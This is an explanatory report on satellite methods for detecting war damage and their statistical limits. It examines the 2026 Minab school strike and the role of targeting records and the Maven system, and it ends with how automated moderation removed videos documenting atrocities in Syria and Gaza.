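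For each pixel, the program computes the average amplitude in the reference period, $\bar{x}_0$, and in the later one, $\bar{x}_1$. It then divides the difference by the amount that chance variation would lead one to expect. In the standard form of the test,

$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_0}{s\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n_0} + \tfrac{1}{n_1}}},$$

where $s$ is the pixel's standard deviation, pooled over both periods, and $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the numbers of images. Suppose that the amplitude over a house falls by 3 units and normally varies by 1. With 30 images before and 5 after, $t$ is about −6.2, which is far outside the normal range. If the same fall happens over a railway yard where the amplitude normally varies by 4, $t$ is only −1.6. The test therefore raises few false alarms in busy places such as stations and airports, although real damage there is also harder to detect.

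The program repeats the calculation for the satellite's northbound and southbound passes and for two orientations of the returning wave. It keeps the largest of the four values, ignoring the sign, because a collapse can either strengthen or weaken the echo. It then averages the results over each building's outline and flags the building if the average exceeds a threshold.

One suggestion in the paper is to set the threshold by statistical significance, for example at the 99% level. But the largest of four values exceeds a given level by chance more often than any one of them does. If the four were independent, a 1% false alarm rate for each would become nearly 4% for the largest. And a significant result only means that the average echo changed, which could be due to a new roof rather than damage.

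### Results in twelve cities

The paper tested the method on 633,199 building outlines in 12 cities in Ukraine, Palestine, Syria and Iraq, with reference labels from United Nations analysts who had marked damage by hand. In the results below, precision is the share of flags that were correct, and recall is the share of damaged buildings that the method found. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen damaged building scores higher than a randomly chosen undamaged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. All the scores give large buildings more weight.

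| Place | Buildings damaged | AUC | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kharkiv | 0.85% | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Mosul | 11.5% | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Mariupol | 31.4% | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Gaza | 33.9% | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Raqqa | 45.4% | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| All 12 cities | | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.52 |

The method ranked buildings slightly better in Kharkiv than in Raqqa, giving a higher AUC, but its F1 was much lower. Fewer than one in a hundred buildings in Kharkiv was damaged, so three quarters of the buildings it flagged were undamaged. The city scores are somewhat inflated because each used a threshold chosen with that city's own labels. The last row uses the same threshold everywhere, which is closer to what a user would face in a new war.

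For the eight Ukrainian cities together, the AUC was 0.88, as high as in the best single city. Differences between cities probably explain part of this. More than half of the undamaged buildings were in Kharkiv, and more than half of the damaged ones were in Mariupol and Rubizhne. Given one damaged and one undamaged building, a program could often rank them correctly by recognising which city had changed more, even if it couldn't tell a damaged house from an undamaged one on the same street.

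The Pixel-Wise T-Test still compares well with a trained classifier applied to a new city. A model that Mueller and colleagues trained only on Aleppo had an AUC of 0.58 in Raqqa, while the T-Test achieved 0.77 there without training, using free images of far lower resolution.

Its false alarms were concentrated near real damage. Half of the wrongly flagged buildings stood within 31 metres of a damaged one, compared with a median of 175 metres for buildings correctly classified as undamaged. About a quarter of the buildings are smaller than one pixel, so the echo from an intact house often includes part of the ruin next door. Disaster classifiers make similar errors with neighbouring buildings, but here the error comes from the sensor, and retraining would not remove it. Some of these flags may also be right, because radar images buildings from the side and may register a broken wall that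 an analyst using overhead images would miss.

Accuracy was lower in Syria and Iraq, probably because fighting during the reference period had already made the echoes irregular. The method's F1 rose to 0.79 for finding any damage within squares 500 metres wide. But more than half of the squares contained a damaged building, so flagging every square would give an F1 of at least 0.67.

### Detecting destruction from one new image

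*Unsupervised detection of building destruction during war* (Racek, Zhang and colleagues, *PNAS Nexus*, 2025) describes a method that uses coherence and needs only one image from after the event. It measures the coherence between successive images 12 days apart and fits a trend to the changes. For each pixel, it then estimates the probability that normal noise would produce a drop as large as the latest one, and it combines these probabilities for each building. As few as eight earlier images were enough. The Pixel-Wise T-Test keeps more spatial detail but needs several images from after the event.

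Neither method needs labelled examples to produce its scores, but labels help in choosing a threshold. Racek and colleagues chose one using 22 harbour buildings destroyed in the 2020 Beirut port explosion, and it gave an F1 of 0.91 in Beirut. The same threshold gave 0.56 in Mariupol, while one chosen with labels from Mariupol gave 0.65. In both cities, the researchers set the share of destroyed buildings in the test at 1%.

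In Gaza before the war, the method wrongly flagged 0.021% of the 172,916 buildings in each 12-day period, or about 36 buildings. If three buildings had collapsed in one of those periods and the method had found them all, 36 of its 39 flags would have been wrong. Racek and colleagues therefore advise against using it to search a wide area for a few destroyed buildings.

### Moving disaster models to a war

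Damage can be graded from sharper optical images, but this usually requires a trained classifier, and most of the training data comes from natural disasters. In *Building Damage Assessment in Conflict Zones*, Risso, Goffi and colleagues (2025) tested whether such classifiers work in Mariupol. They labelled 6,310 buildings in half-metre images from July 2021 and August 2022, partly from United Nations data and partly with help from civil engineers. They ran four networks from the winning xView2 entry, first as trained on the disaster dataset xBD and then after further training on three quarters of the Mariupol image, keeping the remaining quarter for testing.

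With three levels of damage, retraining raised the best network's average F1 from 38% to 59%. Most of the gain came from moderate damage, where the score rose from 31% to 72%. Two of the other networks did slightly worse overall after retraining. A network trained only on Mariupol reached 56%, so training on images of earthquakes and hurricanes as well added just three points.

Risso and colleagues attribute the poor initial results to the different appearance of war damage, but the labels may also be responsible. The team's definition of moderate damage includes minor changes in a building's surroundings, which xBD counts only in cases such as floods and volcanic flows. A classifier trained on xBD could therefore recognise what had happened to a building and still give the wrong label. Retraining would teach it both the new definition and the new kind of damage.

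Gapp, Henry and colleagues, in *Efficient Fine-Tuning For Building Damage Assessment with High-Resolution Optical Satellite Imagery* (2026), labelled 5,075 buildings in six areas of Ukraine. Their starting model, trained on xBD and on artificial disaster scenes, had a damage score of 0.76 to 0.77 on held-out xBD images. They then adapted it to five of the areas at a time and tested it on the remaining one, training a small set of added weights and leaving most of the model unchanged.

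| Test area | Damage score before adaptation | After adaptation to the other five areas |
|---|---|---|
| Bakhmut | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| Hostomel-Irpin | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Lysychansk | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Mariupol | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| Rubizhne | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| Sievierodonetsk | 0.17 | 0.57 |

The model remained weak in Hostomel-Irpin, where it confused major damage with destruction in a cluster of small industrial buildings with metal roofs. Adaptation also made some labels less reliable. In Rubizhne, the F1 score for destroyed buildings fell from 0.76 to 0.43, although the overall score improved.

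Gapp and colleagues also tried adapting the model with only 12 labelled buildings per damage level from the area itself, and they estimate that this labelling takes half an hour. In Mariupol, it raised the damage score from 0.13 to 0.49. The increase is this large partly because the score is a harmonic mean, which one very low value pulls down sharply, and the F1 for major damage had been only 0.04. The ordinary average of the four levels rose from 0.36 to 0.51, still a good gain for so little labelling. But the half hour does not include finding 12 examples of each level, which can take much longer where one level is rare.

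Another option is to train on war damage from the start. Matarova and Suleimenova (2026), in *Satellite-based Conflict Damage Detection*, did this with free optical images of 22 Ukrainian areas, divided into squares 640 metres wide. Their best model had an AUC of 0.911 on a test set with equal numbers of damaged and undamaged squares. It found 91% of the damaged squares and wrongly flagged 21% of the undamaged ones, so about four in five flags were right. Before the researchers balanced the data, only about 14% of the usable squares contained damage. With that proportion, the same error rates would make only about two in five flags right. The researchers also added flipped and rotated copies of some damaged squares before splitting the data into training and test sets, so the test set may include near-duplicates of training examples.

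### Burn scars in Sudan

All these models are built to find damage. The task in Atwal, Pfoser and Rothbart's *Near-Real-Time Conflict-Related Fire Detection in Sudan Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2025) sounds more ambitious, because the title describes the fires as related to the conflict. Their system uses commercial images from Planet Labs, which photographs most places almost daily at a resolution of 3 metres. It compares an image from before a reported incident with one from the day of the incident or shortly afterwards, using red, green, blue and near-infrared light.

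The program cuts both images into tiles of 32 by 32 pixels, or about 96 metres across. A neural network called a variational autoencoder turns each tile into a list of 128 numbers. The network learned to do this by compressing and rebuilding images of floods, fires and other disasters elsewhere, without labels and without any images of Sudan. If $z_0$ and $z_1$ are the lists for one tile before and after the incident, its score is

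$$d = 1 - \frac{z_0 \cdot z_1}{\lVert z_0 \rVert\,\lVert z_1 \rVert}.$$

The score is near 0 when the two lists have the same proportions and grows as the proportions diverge. The calculation is not specific to fire, so a flooded street or a cleared field could also score highly. The researchers could treat high scores as signs of burning because they had chosen places and dates with reported fires.

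Tests of the system covered five incidents from 2024. An airstrike, reportedly by the Sudanese Armed Forces, hit Gandahar Market in Omdurman. In El Fasher, fighting between the army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a rival paramilitary group, affected at least 7,800 structures. The other three incidents were in villages near El Fasher, in an area where RSF-led forces had attacked about 17 villages.

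| Site | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 of the best older method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandahar Market | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| El Fasher | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Muqrin | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Jaranga | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Sarafaya | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.69 |

The new method had the highest F1 at every site, but 20% to 40% of the tiles it flagged were false positives, mostly because of debris that looked charred or material left from earlier fires. It also missed small, scattered fires. Atwal and colleagues estimate that results could be ready 24 to 30 hours after the satellite takes the image, if the sky is clear and the two images line up.

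The researchers used other evidence to link the fires to the conflict. They began with incidents documented by human rights organisations, the United Nations and ACLED, a project that catalogues political violence, and added social media posts and interviews with people affected by the attacks. They then selected incidents that the reports attributed to fire and that had a clear image within 24 hours. At least three analysts marked the burned tiles, and the team checked the fires against data from NASA's heat-detecting satellites.

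This is a sound way to test whether a program can outline a known fire, but it provides no evidence that the program can distinguish an attack from a farmer clearing a field or a kitchen fire that spread, because none of the five sites burned in either of those ways. The reported precision is the share of flagged tiles that had burned, and the share that had burned in attacks could be far lower if someone ran the program across all of Darfur. Atwal and colleagues say that attributing causes is outside the scope of their study. They intend the system for checking reported incidents, and its tests are much more relevant to that use.

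A hypothetical example shows how much the missing context matters. Suppose a region has 500 new burn scars in a month, 50 of them caused by attacks, and a detector flags all 500 and nothing else. Only 10% of its alerts concern attacks. A land-use map shows that 95 of the scars are among houses. Attacks caused 45 of these, so counting only alerts among houses raises the share to 47%. News of violence in the preceding two days matches 40 of those 45 scars and only 2 of the other 50, so 95% of alerts among houses with a matching report concern attacks.

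Each step improves accuracy without changing the image or the detector. The last step has a serious drawback, though, because an investigator who dismissed every scar without a matching report would miss five attacks on homes, possibly in places where no news can get out.

### Change, damage, cause and responsibility

Reports of destruction from space often run four different questions together, and images are much better evidence for some than for others.

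| Question | What images can contribute | What else investigators need |
|---|---|---|
| Did something change? | Usually the answer, if comparable earlier images exist | The correct place and date of each image |
| Was it damage? | Often the answer for large buildings and sharp images | A definition of damage, and an inspection where it is slight or hidden |
| What caused it? | Clues such as smoke, timing and the pattern of destruction | Event reports, normal land use and testimony |
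| Who did it, and why? | Occasional clues, such as which homes burned | Testimony and records of who was present and what they intended |

An image went viral during the violence in El Fasher. The person who posted it suggested that it showed dozens of bodies on the ground, but Van Den Hoek told Sharp that it showed cattle around a tree in 2022, before the war began. The false story probably drew more attention on social media than the well-documented massacres in the same city. The capture date alone would have ruled out a wartime killing, and knowing how people used the land would have made cattle an obvious possibility.

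Some real changes are not damage. *Changes in Gaza* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) labels six kinds of change in images from 2023 and 2024, three of which are new buildings, camps and greenhouses. Its model had an F1 of 85% for building damage but found only 29% of the damaged farmland, even though the paper reports the version that did best on the test images. A map of the model's output would make farms look much less affected than they were.

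Estimates of damage can differ several-fold depending on how damage is defined. In early March 2024, Racek and colleagues estimated that the war had destroyed 10.3% of Gaza's buildings. *Time-series satellite remote sensing reveals gradually increasing war damage*, which used a deep-learning model, put the damaged share of housing at 58.4% at about the same date. Counting only the buildings it classed as destroyed lowers that figure to 15.4% and removes most of the gap. The studies also started from different inventories, 172,916 buildings for Racek and colleagues and 288,000 for the other paper, so their counts of destroyed buildings, about 17,800 and 44,305, differ by much more than the percentages.

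The Beirut port explosion shows why the cause of damage is harder to establish than the damage itself. Racek and colleagues used the explosion to test a method for detecting war damage because its effects resembled those of an attack, but it was an accident in which 2,750 tons of ammonium nitrate ignited (The Debrief, 2025). The radar signal was useful for the test because it did not depend on whether anyone had meant to destroy the buildings.

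Sometimes the circumstances make the cause clear even when the detection method cannot identify it. In the period that included the first days of the Gaza war, the method of Racek and colleagues flagged 1.57% of buildings as destroyed, about 75 times the earlier rate of false alarms. If construction, accidents and noise had continued as before, they would account for only about 1% of those flags, so an analyst could reasonably attribute nearly all the rest to the war. Burn scars in a farming region are harder to attribute to war when fires are common there in peacetime. In El Fasher, where two armed forces were fighting, knowing that combat destroyed a house would still not show who fired.

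Survivors of the 2017 massacre in the Myanmar village of Chut Pyin fled to Bangladesh, where they described how soldiers had killed several hundred civilians from the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. Satellite data later showed burned houses in the mainly Rohingya part of the village. Space.com's *'The violence leaves a mark'* (2026) calls this undeniable proof that the army had targeted the minority. The pattern is strong evidence against an accidental fire, but only someone who knows who lived in those houses can tell from it who was targeted, and it was the survivors who identified the attackers as soldiers.

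### The case for automation

Waiting for testimony before looking at images would often take too long. Valerie Sticher, a political scientist at the University of Zurich, told Space.com that satellite data was the first reliable information to come out of the area of ethnic cleansing in Myanmar, which was closed to independent journalists and investigators. Some villages may have no witnesses. The conflict researcher Hannes Mueller said that Myanmar's military often kills everyone in a village it clears, but that it usually also destroys the houses, which satellites can detect.

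An automatic alert can also be worth acting on without establishing a cause, because it can tell people where to look. In February 2021, during the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region, the research organisation Vigil Monitor noticed that a NASA fire-monitoring system had recorded a single fire on a road in the village of Adi Chilo. Most of the region was closed and its communications were down. According to XCEPT's *How can researchers better navigate the profits and perils of satellite and open source investigations*, the team requested a detailed image, which showed burnt-out vehicles, houses and food stocks. At first inspection, the damage appeared to be from a battle.

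Analysts could not sustain a search like this by hand across a whole country. One set of new high-resolution images of all Ukraine would cost about $13.9 million, excluding analysis. Van Den Hoek's group used free radar images to release its first damage map of Gaza within seven days of the war's start. It then produced updates every week for a year, and the fastest took four hours. A moderately accurate program can be very useful for this kind of search if people treat its flags as places to investigate.

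Automation still depends on someone having already collected the right images. Van Den Hoek's group found almost no pre-war images of Khartoum from the radar satellites it normally used. Mueller describes the same problem in the Syrian city of Homs, where satellites began taking high-resolution images intensively only after the army had attacked. Governments can also restrict access to images. In 2026, the United States ordered American companies to stop releasing high-resolution images of the Strait of Hormuz and asked Europe to delay its own by 24 hours.

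## The Minab school strike: a building whose use had changed

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. The building had once been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, and the database from which the US military draws its targets still described it as an IRGC facility. Satellite images had shown its conversion into a school years earlier, and at least one American analyst had noticed the change, but nobody corrected the record that the rest of the targeting process relied on.

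Reported death tolls vary. Bloomberg counts more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children, in an investigation that also ran in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Straight Arrow News cites Amnesty International's count of 156 dead, including 120 children, and Iranian state media's count of 168 children and 14 teachers.

### How the building changed

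| Date | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Satellite images show the building and the base in one compound |
| 2015–2017 | Walls go up between the school and the base, and the school gets its own entrance |
| 2018 | A satellite image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch, assembly rows and play markings |
| 2019 | An American analyst records that the site has changed |
| December 2025 | Satellite images show dozens of people, apparently playing in the schoolyard |
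| February 2026 | The targeting database still lists an IRGC facility |

The sources give slightly different dates for the construction. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dates the separating wall to 2015, CNN found a fence and a separate entrance in images from 2016, and Bloomberg reports that the work was finished by 2017. These dates are compatible, because an image of completed work shows only that it was done by the time the image was taken. The images from December 2025 also come from CNN's reporting, which the Greek news site Sofokleous10 (2026) summarised.

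Play markings are hard to explain on a naval base, although a wall could divide two parts of a base and soldiers play football too. The school was also no secret. A scan of Iranian business listings turned it up, according to Albergotti's (2026) article for the news site Semafor, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

In June, Bloomberg reported on the analyst's note listed in the table, in an article that the Los Angeles Times carried as *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). While examining possible future targets, the analyst entered remarks about the site in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official targeting database, so the remarks never reached commanders. Others reviewed the building several times over the following years, but none of them updated the database either.

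The June article also cites a *New York Times* finding that targeting officials were using seven-year-old images. Images from about 2019 would have been recent enough to show the walls, the entrance and the painted playground, so their age does not fully explain the strike. If the figure is right, the label was older than the images, and newer images would not have helped unless somebody compared them with the label.

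### Why the record was out of date

The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often relies on people typing in updates. Under the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, it is still the authoritative source for target lists and for lists of places that forces must not strike. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2020 that MIDB could not meet current needs. A more automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule.

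Outdated entries in targeting data are a familiar problem. In the mid-2010s, some American targeting data for Syria turned out to be 10 or 20 years old. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, intelligence staff took more than a year to update critical information on several thousand targets there. Before the Iran war, intelligence staff updated mobile and higher-threat sites first, but ran out of time and left fixed ones largely unverified, according to *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), a summary of CNN's reporting.

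That order of work makes sense if the main worry is that a target will have moved. Buildings stay where they are, so an old entry will usually still have the right coordinates. But their use can change, and the chance of this grows with the age of the entry. If a share $h$ of listed sites changes use each year and nobody updates the list, the share of wrong entries after $t$ years is

$$1 - (1-h)^t,$$

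assuming that no site changes back. With an invented rate of 1% a year, nearly 10% of the entries are wrong after ten years. In a list of 1,000 targets, that is about 96 sites.

### What the Maven Smart System does

The first day's target list passed through the Maven Smart System, and much of the argument about the strike concerns this software. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, traces the software to 2017, when a Pentagon team started Project Maven to search drone footage for possible militant hideouts. The American company Palantir has since developed it into a system for planning whole operations. It combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data on one screen, where an officer can choose a target, find the unit best placed to hit it and get a suggested plan of attack.

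In late 2024, Maven was connected to Claude, Anthropic's language model. Officers could then generate lists of a given kind of target, such as radar stations, ranked by strategic importance. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets, but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. According to Air Force Times, it also drafts a legal justification for each strike.

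It is easy to lump all this together as "AI targeting", but the parts use different information and can fail separately.

| Part | What it receives | What it produces | Reported role at Minab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object recognition | Drone and satellite images | Labels for things in the images | None reported |
| Data fusion and planning | More than 150 data inputs, including target records | A combined picture, ranked targets and suggested plans | The site went in with its old label and came out as a recommended first-day target |
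| Records supplied by people | Analysts' entries, often typed by hand | The official description of each site | Still listed an IRGC facility |

No public evidence shows that an image classifier examined the school and labelled it a military building. Albergotti reports that the site was probably a "deliberate target", meaning one that planners select in advance from intelligence and satellite images. The military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. Human reviewers would normally have looked at the site again in the last day or two before the strike. If something had seemed odd, they would have asked for a computer-vision comparison of old and new images. It is unclear whether anyone did.

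Accuracy figures for image recognition software therefore have little bearing on this case. A classifier could correctly label the school as a two-storey building with a walled yard, and that label would be consistent with a record listing it as an IRGC facility.

The planning software worked from the same record. Centcom, the US command responsible for the war, had made the IRGC's naval forces a high priority, so it was reasonable for the software to recommend a site that the database listed as one of their facilities. Any legal justification drafted from the record could likewise be sound on the facts supplied and still justify an attack on a school. The error resembles the one in the earlier example, where a register listed family homes as warehouses.

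### Competing accounts of the cause

In March, officials told The New York Times that the error was probably a common kind of human mistake in wartime and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. In an article a week later, Albergotti blamed the people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs. The article's sources were former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign. Albergotti also argued that AI probably would not have made the same mistake, since a closer look at the images or an internet search could have revealed the school.

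CNN's reporting in July shifted attention from analysts to commanders. Three sources told the network that military databases contained warnings that some information about Iranian targets was badly out of date. A senior officer had to approve adding any site with such a warning to the strike list, according to Sofokleous10. Commanders approved some of these sites anyway, including the school. According to Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, two of the sources said commanders had done this for "expediency" and that the decision contributed directly to the strike.

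In Bloomberg's September investigation, officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry described an accumulation of smaller failures. The government wanted an overwhelming first blow, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, which left little time to finalize the target list. Maven reduced much of the work of preparing such lists from hours to several minutes. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut most of the staff who work to prevent civilian harm, including nine of the ten at Centcom, and nobody from that team reviewed the site. Some Centcom personnel also relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials did not make clear why the personnel expected this.

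Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data, but added that users often come to understand such tools differently from what the contract provides. Palantir may well be right that the software did what the contract required, but that doesn't answer the officials' complaint, because a program can contribute to an error without malfunctioning if its users skip a check they think it performs.

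Bloomberg's sources were probably the best placed to know, although they spoke anonymously and said they could not share everything. Much of what they described is compatible with the earlier reports. Semafor's account mostly explains how the record came to be wrong, and the later accounts explain why nobody stopped the strike.

The July and September accounts are harder to reconcile. CNN's sources described warnings that commanders overrode, while Bloomberg's described staff who were counting on software to warn them. Both could be true if the warnings did not carry over from the databases into Maven, or if senior officers saw them and the staff preparing the list did not. Warnings that never reached the staff would call for a software fix, but if commanders read and dismissed them, the remedy would have to address who can override a warning and how much time they have to consider it.

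The Pentagon's own findings might settle this, but they were still unpublished on 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). An Air Force general from outside Centcom led the investigation and submitted a report in April. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* described plans to delay its release until after the elections at the earliest. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress contain provisions meant to force its release. President Trump has said that nobody may ever be able to determine what happened.

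In September, the United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, both at Minab and in another strike the same day. It concluded that the US had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times's *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the report is not binding, but the legal duty it applies is well established. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) likewise says that an attacker must do everything feasible to verify a target, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. An attacker relying on an old record therefore has reason to check the target again.

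### Whether people supplied the missing context

A common argument for keeping people in automated processes is that they supply context that machines lack. The analyst at Minab did this in 2019 by noticing and recording that the site had changed. But the record was in a tool that the targeting database could not read, so a good procedure for reviewing targets after someone raises a concern would help more than another observant analyst. In July, Kaine (2026), a US senator, asked Hegseth what formal procedures exist for such reviews.

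The people who handled the strike after the analyst mostly didn't know what the analyst knew. A strike traditionally passes through intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. A lawyer can judge whether an IRGC facility is a lawful target, but can't tell that the building has become a school unless somebody supplies a recent image or a report from the ground. Albergotti similarly says the final reviewers would have had little reason for doubt unless they compared current satellite photographs with older ones.

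Adding reviewers helps much less when they share a source. Suppose each of five reviewers has an 80% chance of spotting a wrong label. If they miss errors independently, all five miss it with probability $0.2^5$, or about 1 in 3,000. But if they all rely on the same record and the same images, they will tend to miss the same things. In the extreme case, where either all five spot the error or none does, the chance of missing it is still 1 in 5.

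The civilian-harm team might have broken this pattern, because it maps the civilian surroundings of a target and assesses whether non-combatants are present. Such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine in recent years. Bloomberg's account leaves open whether a review would have raised questions about the site. Still, reviewers who start by looking for civilians have a better chance of finding a school than those who start from the target record.

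Targeting doctrine also includes an optional step called target vetting, in which officials examine new images and any disagreement about what a target is. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that it would be "unthinkable" to skip this step before the opening day of a campaign. Centcom reportedly vetted targets before the war. If the school was among them, the reviewers in this step also missed that the building's use had changed.

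### Whether another automated check would have prevented the strike

Some targeting experts hope that software will catch such errors by comparing target records with public sources. An automated check against Google Maps, for example, could flag a site for a person to examine. The Minab case supports the first part of this idea, that software could detect the error. Public evidence that the site was an elementary school had been accumulating for a decade, and it plainly contradicted the label "IRGC facility". A program that searched for the address or compared the record with recent images would probably have found a reason to doubt the label.

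Detecting change alone would have been less useful because, as with burn scars in Sudan, it would not have shown the reason for the change. New walls on a military site could be new military construction. The check would have had to connect the change to evidence that children were using the building.

It is much less certain whether a flag would have stopped the missiles. If CNN's sources are right, the record already carried a warning and a senior officer approved the target anyway. A more specific warning might have worked better. Suppose a hypothetical list has 1,000 targets, 600 of them with outdated records, and 10 of those 600 are now in civilian use. A warning about the age of the record appears 600 times and points to a real error in fewer than 2% of cases. A hurried commander could easily start treating it as a formality. Now suppose a cross-check against maps and recent images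 finds 9 of the 10 civilian sites and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990 targets. It produces about 59 flags, of which about 15% are right. At ten minutes each, examining them takes about 10 hours of staff time, compared with 100 hours for the 600 old records.

On these numbers the cross-check is well worth having, but it still misses one civilian site. Its real error rates would depend on how well maps cover the country and how often the images are updated. An enemy who knew about the check could list a barracks as a school, so a person would have to investigate flagged sites before deciding what to strike.

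Palantir has since added something of this kind. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for facts that would disqualify it and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. It has already caught some anomalies. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises later Bloomberg reporting, describes dozens of changes to the system and greater use of public information about civilian activity near targets. These reports are encouraging, but they don't give the number of anomalies caught, false alarms raised or errors missed.

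Maven still cannot correct an outdated entry in the authoritative databases. If it flags a school and an officer removes the site from one strike list, the next person to draw up a list may still see the old label. The analyst's note had the same weakness in 2019. Staff who expected Maven to catch outdated records before it had that function may check even less carefully now that it does. This is a risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily.

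Small error rates matter because there were so many strikes. By the White House's count, American forces hit more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war. If one target in a thousand had changed use without anyone correcting the record, that would be 13 sites. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often come from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI can speed up such errors if it copies what the military already does. Lewis thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. Cohen reported that, as of early July, the Pentagon had not ordered the full review of satellite images and other intelligence that normally follows a noteworthy strike. A US official said the independent investigation was meant to replace that review.

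## War videos on social media: evidence of abuse or forbidden violence

Investigators who cannot enter a war zone often depend on videos that people there post online. The companies that host these videos use classifiers to remove gore and extremist propaganda, but footage of an atrocity looks the same whether a witness or an admirer of the killers uploads it. Many real videos resemble the first section's invented clip, which 70 accounts shared to document abuse and 30 to praise it.

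### YouTube's removals in 2017

In the summer of 2017, YouTube introduced an AI system to find violent videos that might be extremist propaganda or might disturb viewers. Almost overnight, it shut down the channels of 900 groups and individuals documenting the war in Syria, according to The Intercept's *YouTube and Facebook Are Removing Evidence of Atrocities*. Those affected included the Idlib Media Center, one of the few groups producing videos from the last rebel-controlled province, and Bellingcat, a British organisation that analyses images from conflicts, which lost a channel.

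YouTube had reason to automate moderation, since the Islamic State had used polished execution videos to recruit, governments wanted such material gone within hours, and users were uploading far more video than people could watch. But its system could not reliably determine why someone had posted a video. Juniper Downs, YouTube's director of public policy, told The Intercept that a clip of a terrorist attack may be news reporting if a journalist uploads it and glorification of violence if someone else does. According to TIME's *These Tech Companies Managed to Eradicate ISIS Content*, Facebook's rules similarly allowed a moderator to leave one video up and take down an identical copy, depending on each poster's purpose.

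A trial in Sweden shows how such videos can serve as evidence. Haisam Omar Sakhanh, a former Syrian rebel, had taken part in executing bound prisoners and claimed that they had first had a lengthy trial. The prosecutor, Henrik Attorps, found YouTube videos of the battle in which the rebels had captured the prisoners. The videos' upload times and time-stamped Facebook posts showed that at most 48 hours had passed between the announcement of the attack and the killings. The court sentenced Sakhanh to life in prison. As a prosecutor, Attorps worried that companies were removing such material, but as a citizen he was also a little relieved, because it can disturb people and serve as propaganda.

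Estimates of the total loss are rougher. Syrian Archive, a non-profit in Berlin, had saved copies of 1.7 million YouTube videos by 2020, and 16% of the originals, or about 272,000, were no longer on the site. Its founder, Hadi Al Khatib, said in CJR's *YouTube takedowns are making it hard to document war crimes* (2019) that YouTube had removed more than 200,000 videos. These figures don't show how many of the videos a classifier had picked out, or how many complied with YouTube's rules. The 900 shutdowns are better evidence against the classifier, because they came right after its launch, which YouTube admitted it had handled badly. YouTube restored some channels when human rights groups vouched for them, but Al Khatib said that it often deleted them again a few days later.

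Human review did not always help. In late 2019, Facebook's algorithms and some of its users flagged Eye on Alhasakah, a Syrian news page with 50,000 followers, for extremist content. A human moderator wrongly concluded that the page was sharing violent videos to praise them and banned it. Facebook restored it about 12 weeks later, after TIME asked about it. The moderator made this mistake even though the whole page was available as context.

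### The Al-Shifa Hospital video

In the second week of November 2023, an Instagram user posted a video from Gaza City after an apparent strike on or near Al-Shifa Hospital. It showed injured and lifeless people on the ground, including a child with a severe head injury. The user wrote in Arabic and English that the "usurping occupation", meaning the Israeli army, had targeted the hospital, and tagged human rights and news organisations. Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, removed the post. The user took the case to the Oversight Board, an independent body whose rulings on individual posts bind the company. Its *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision of December 2023 describes how Meta's systems handled the post.

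Meta's rules banned any video that showed people's internal organs outside a medical setting. A video of a violent death without visible organs could stay up, but only adults could watch it, after clicking through a warning screen. The introduction to the policy allowed graphic material that people share to condemn abuses or raise awareness of them. But the rule on organs contained no such exception, and Meta told its reviewers to apply rules of this kind exactly as written.

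After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October, Meta lowered the confidence threshold at which its classifiers removed violent and graphic content from Israel and Gaza. It did the same for hate speech, incitement and bullying, according to the Oversight Board. The thresholds were still below their earlier levels on 11 December.

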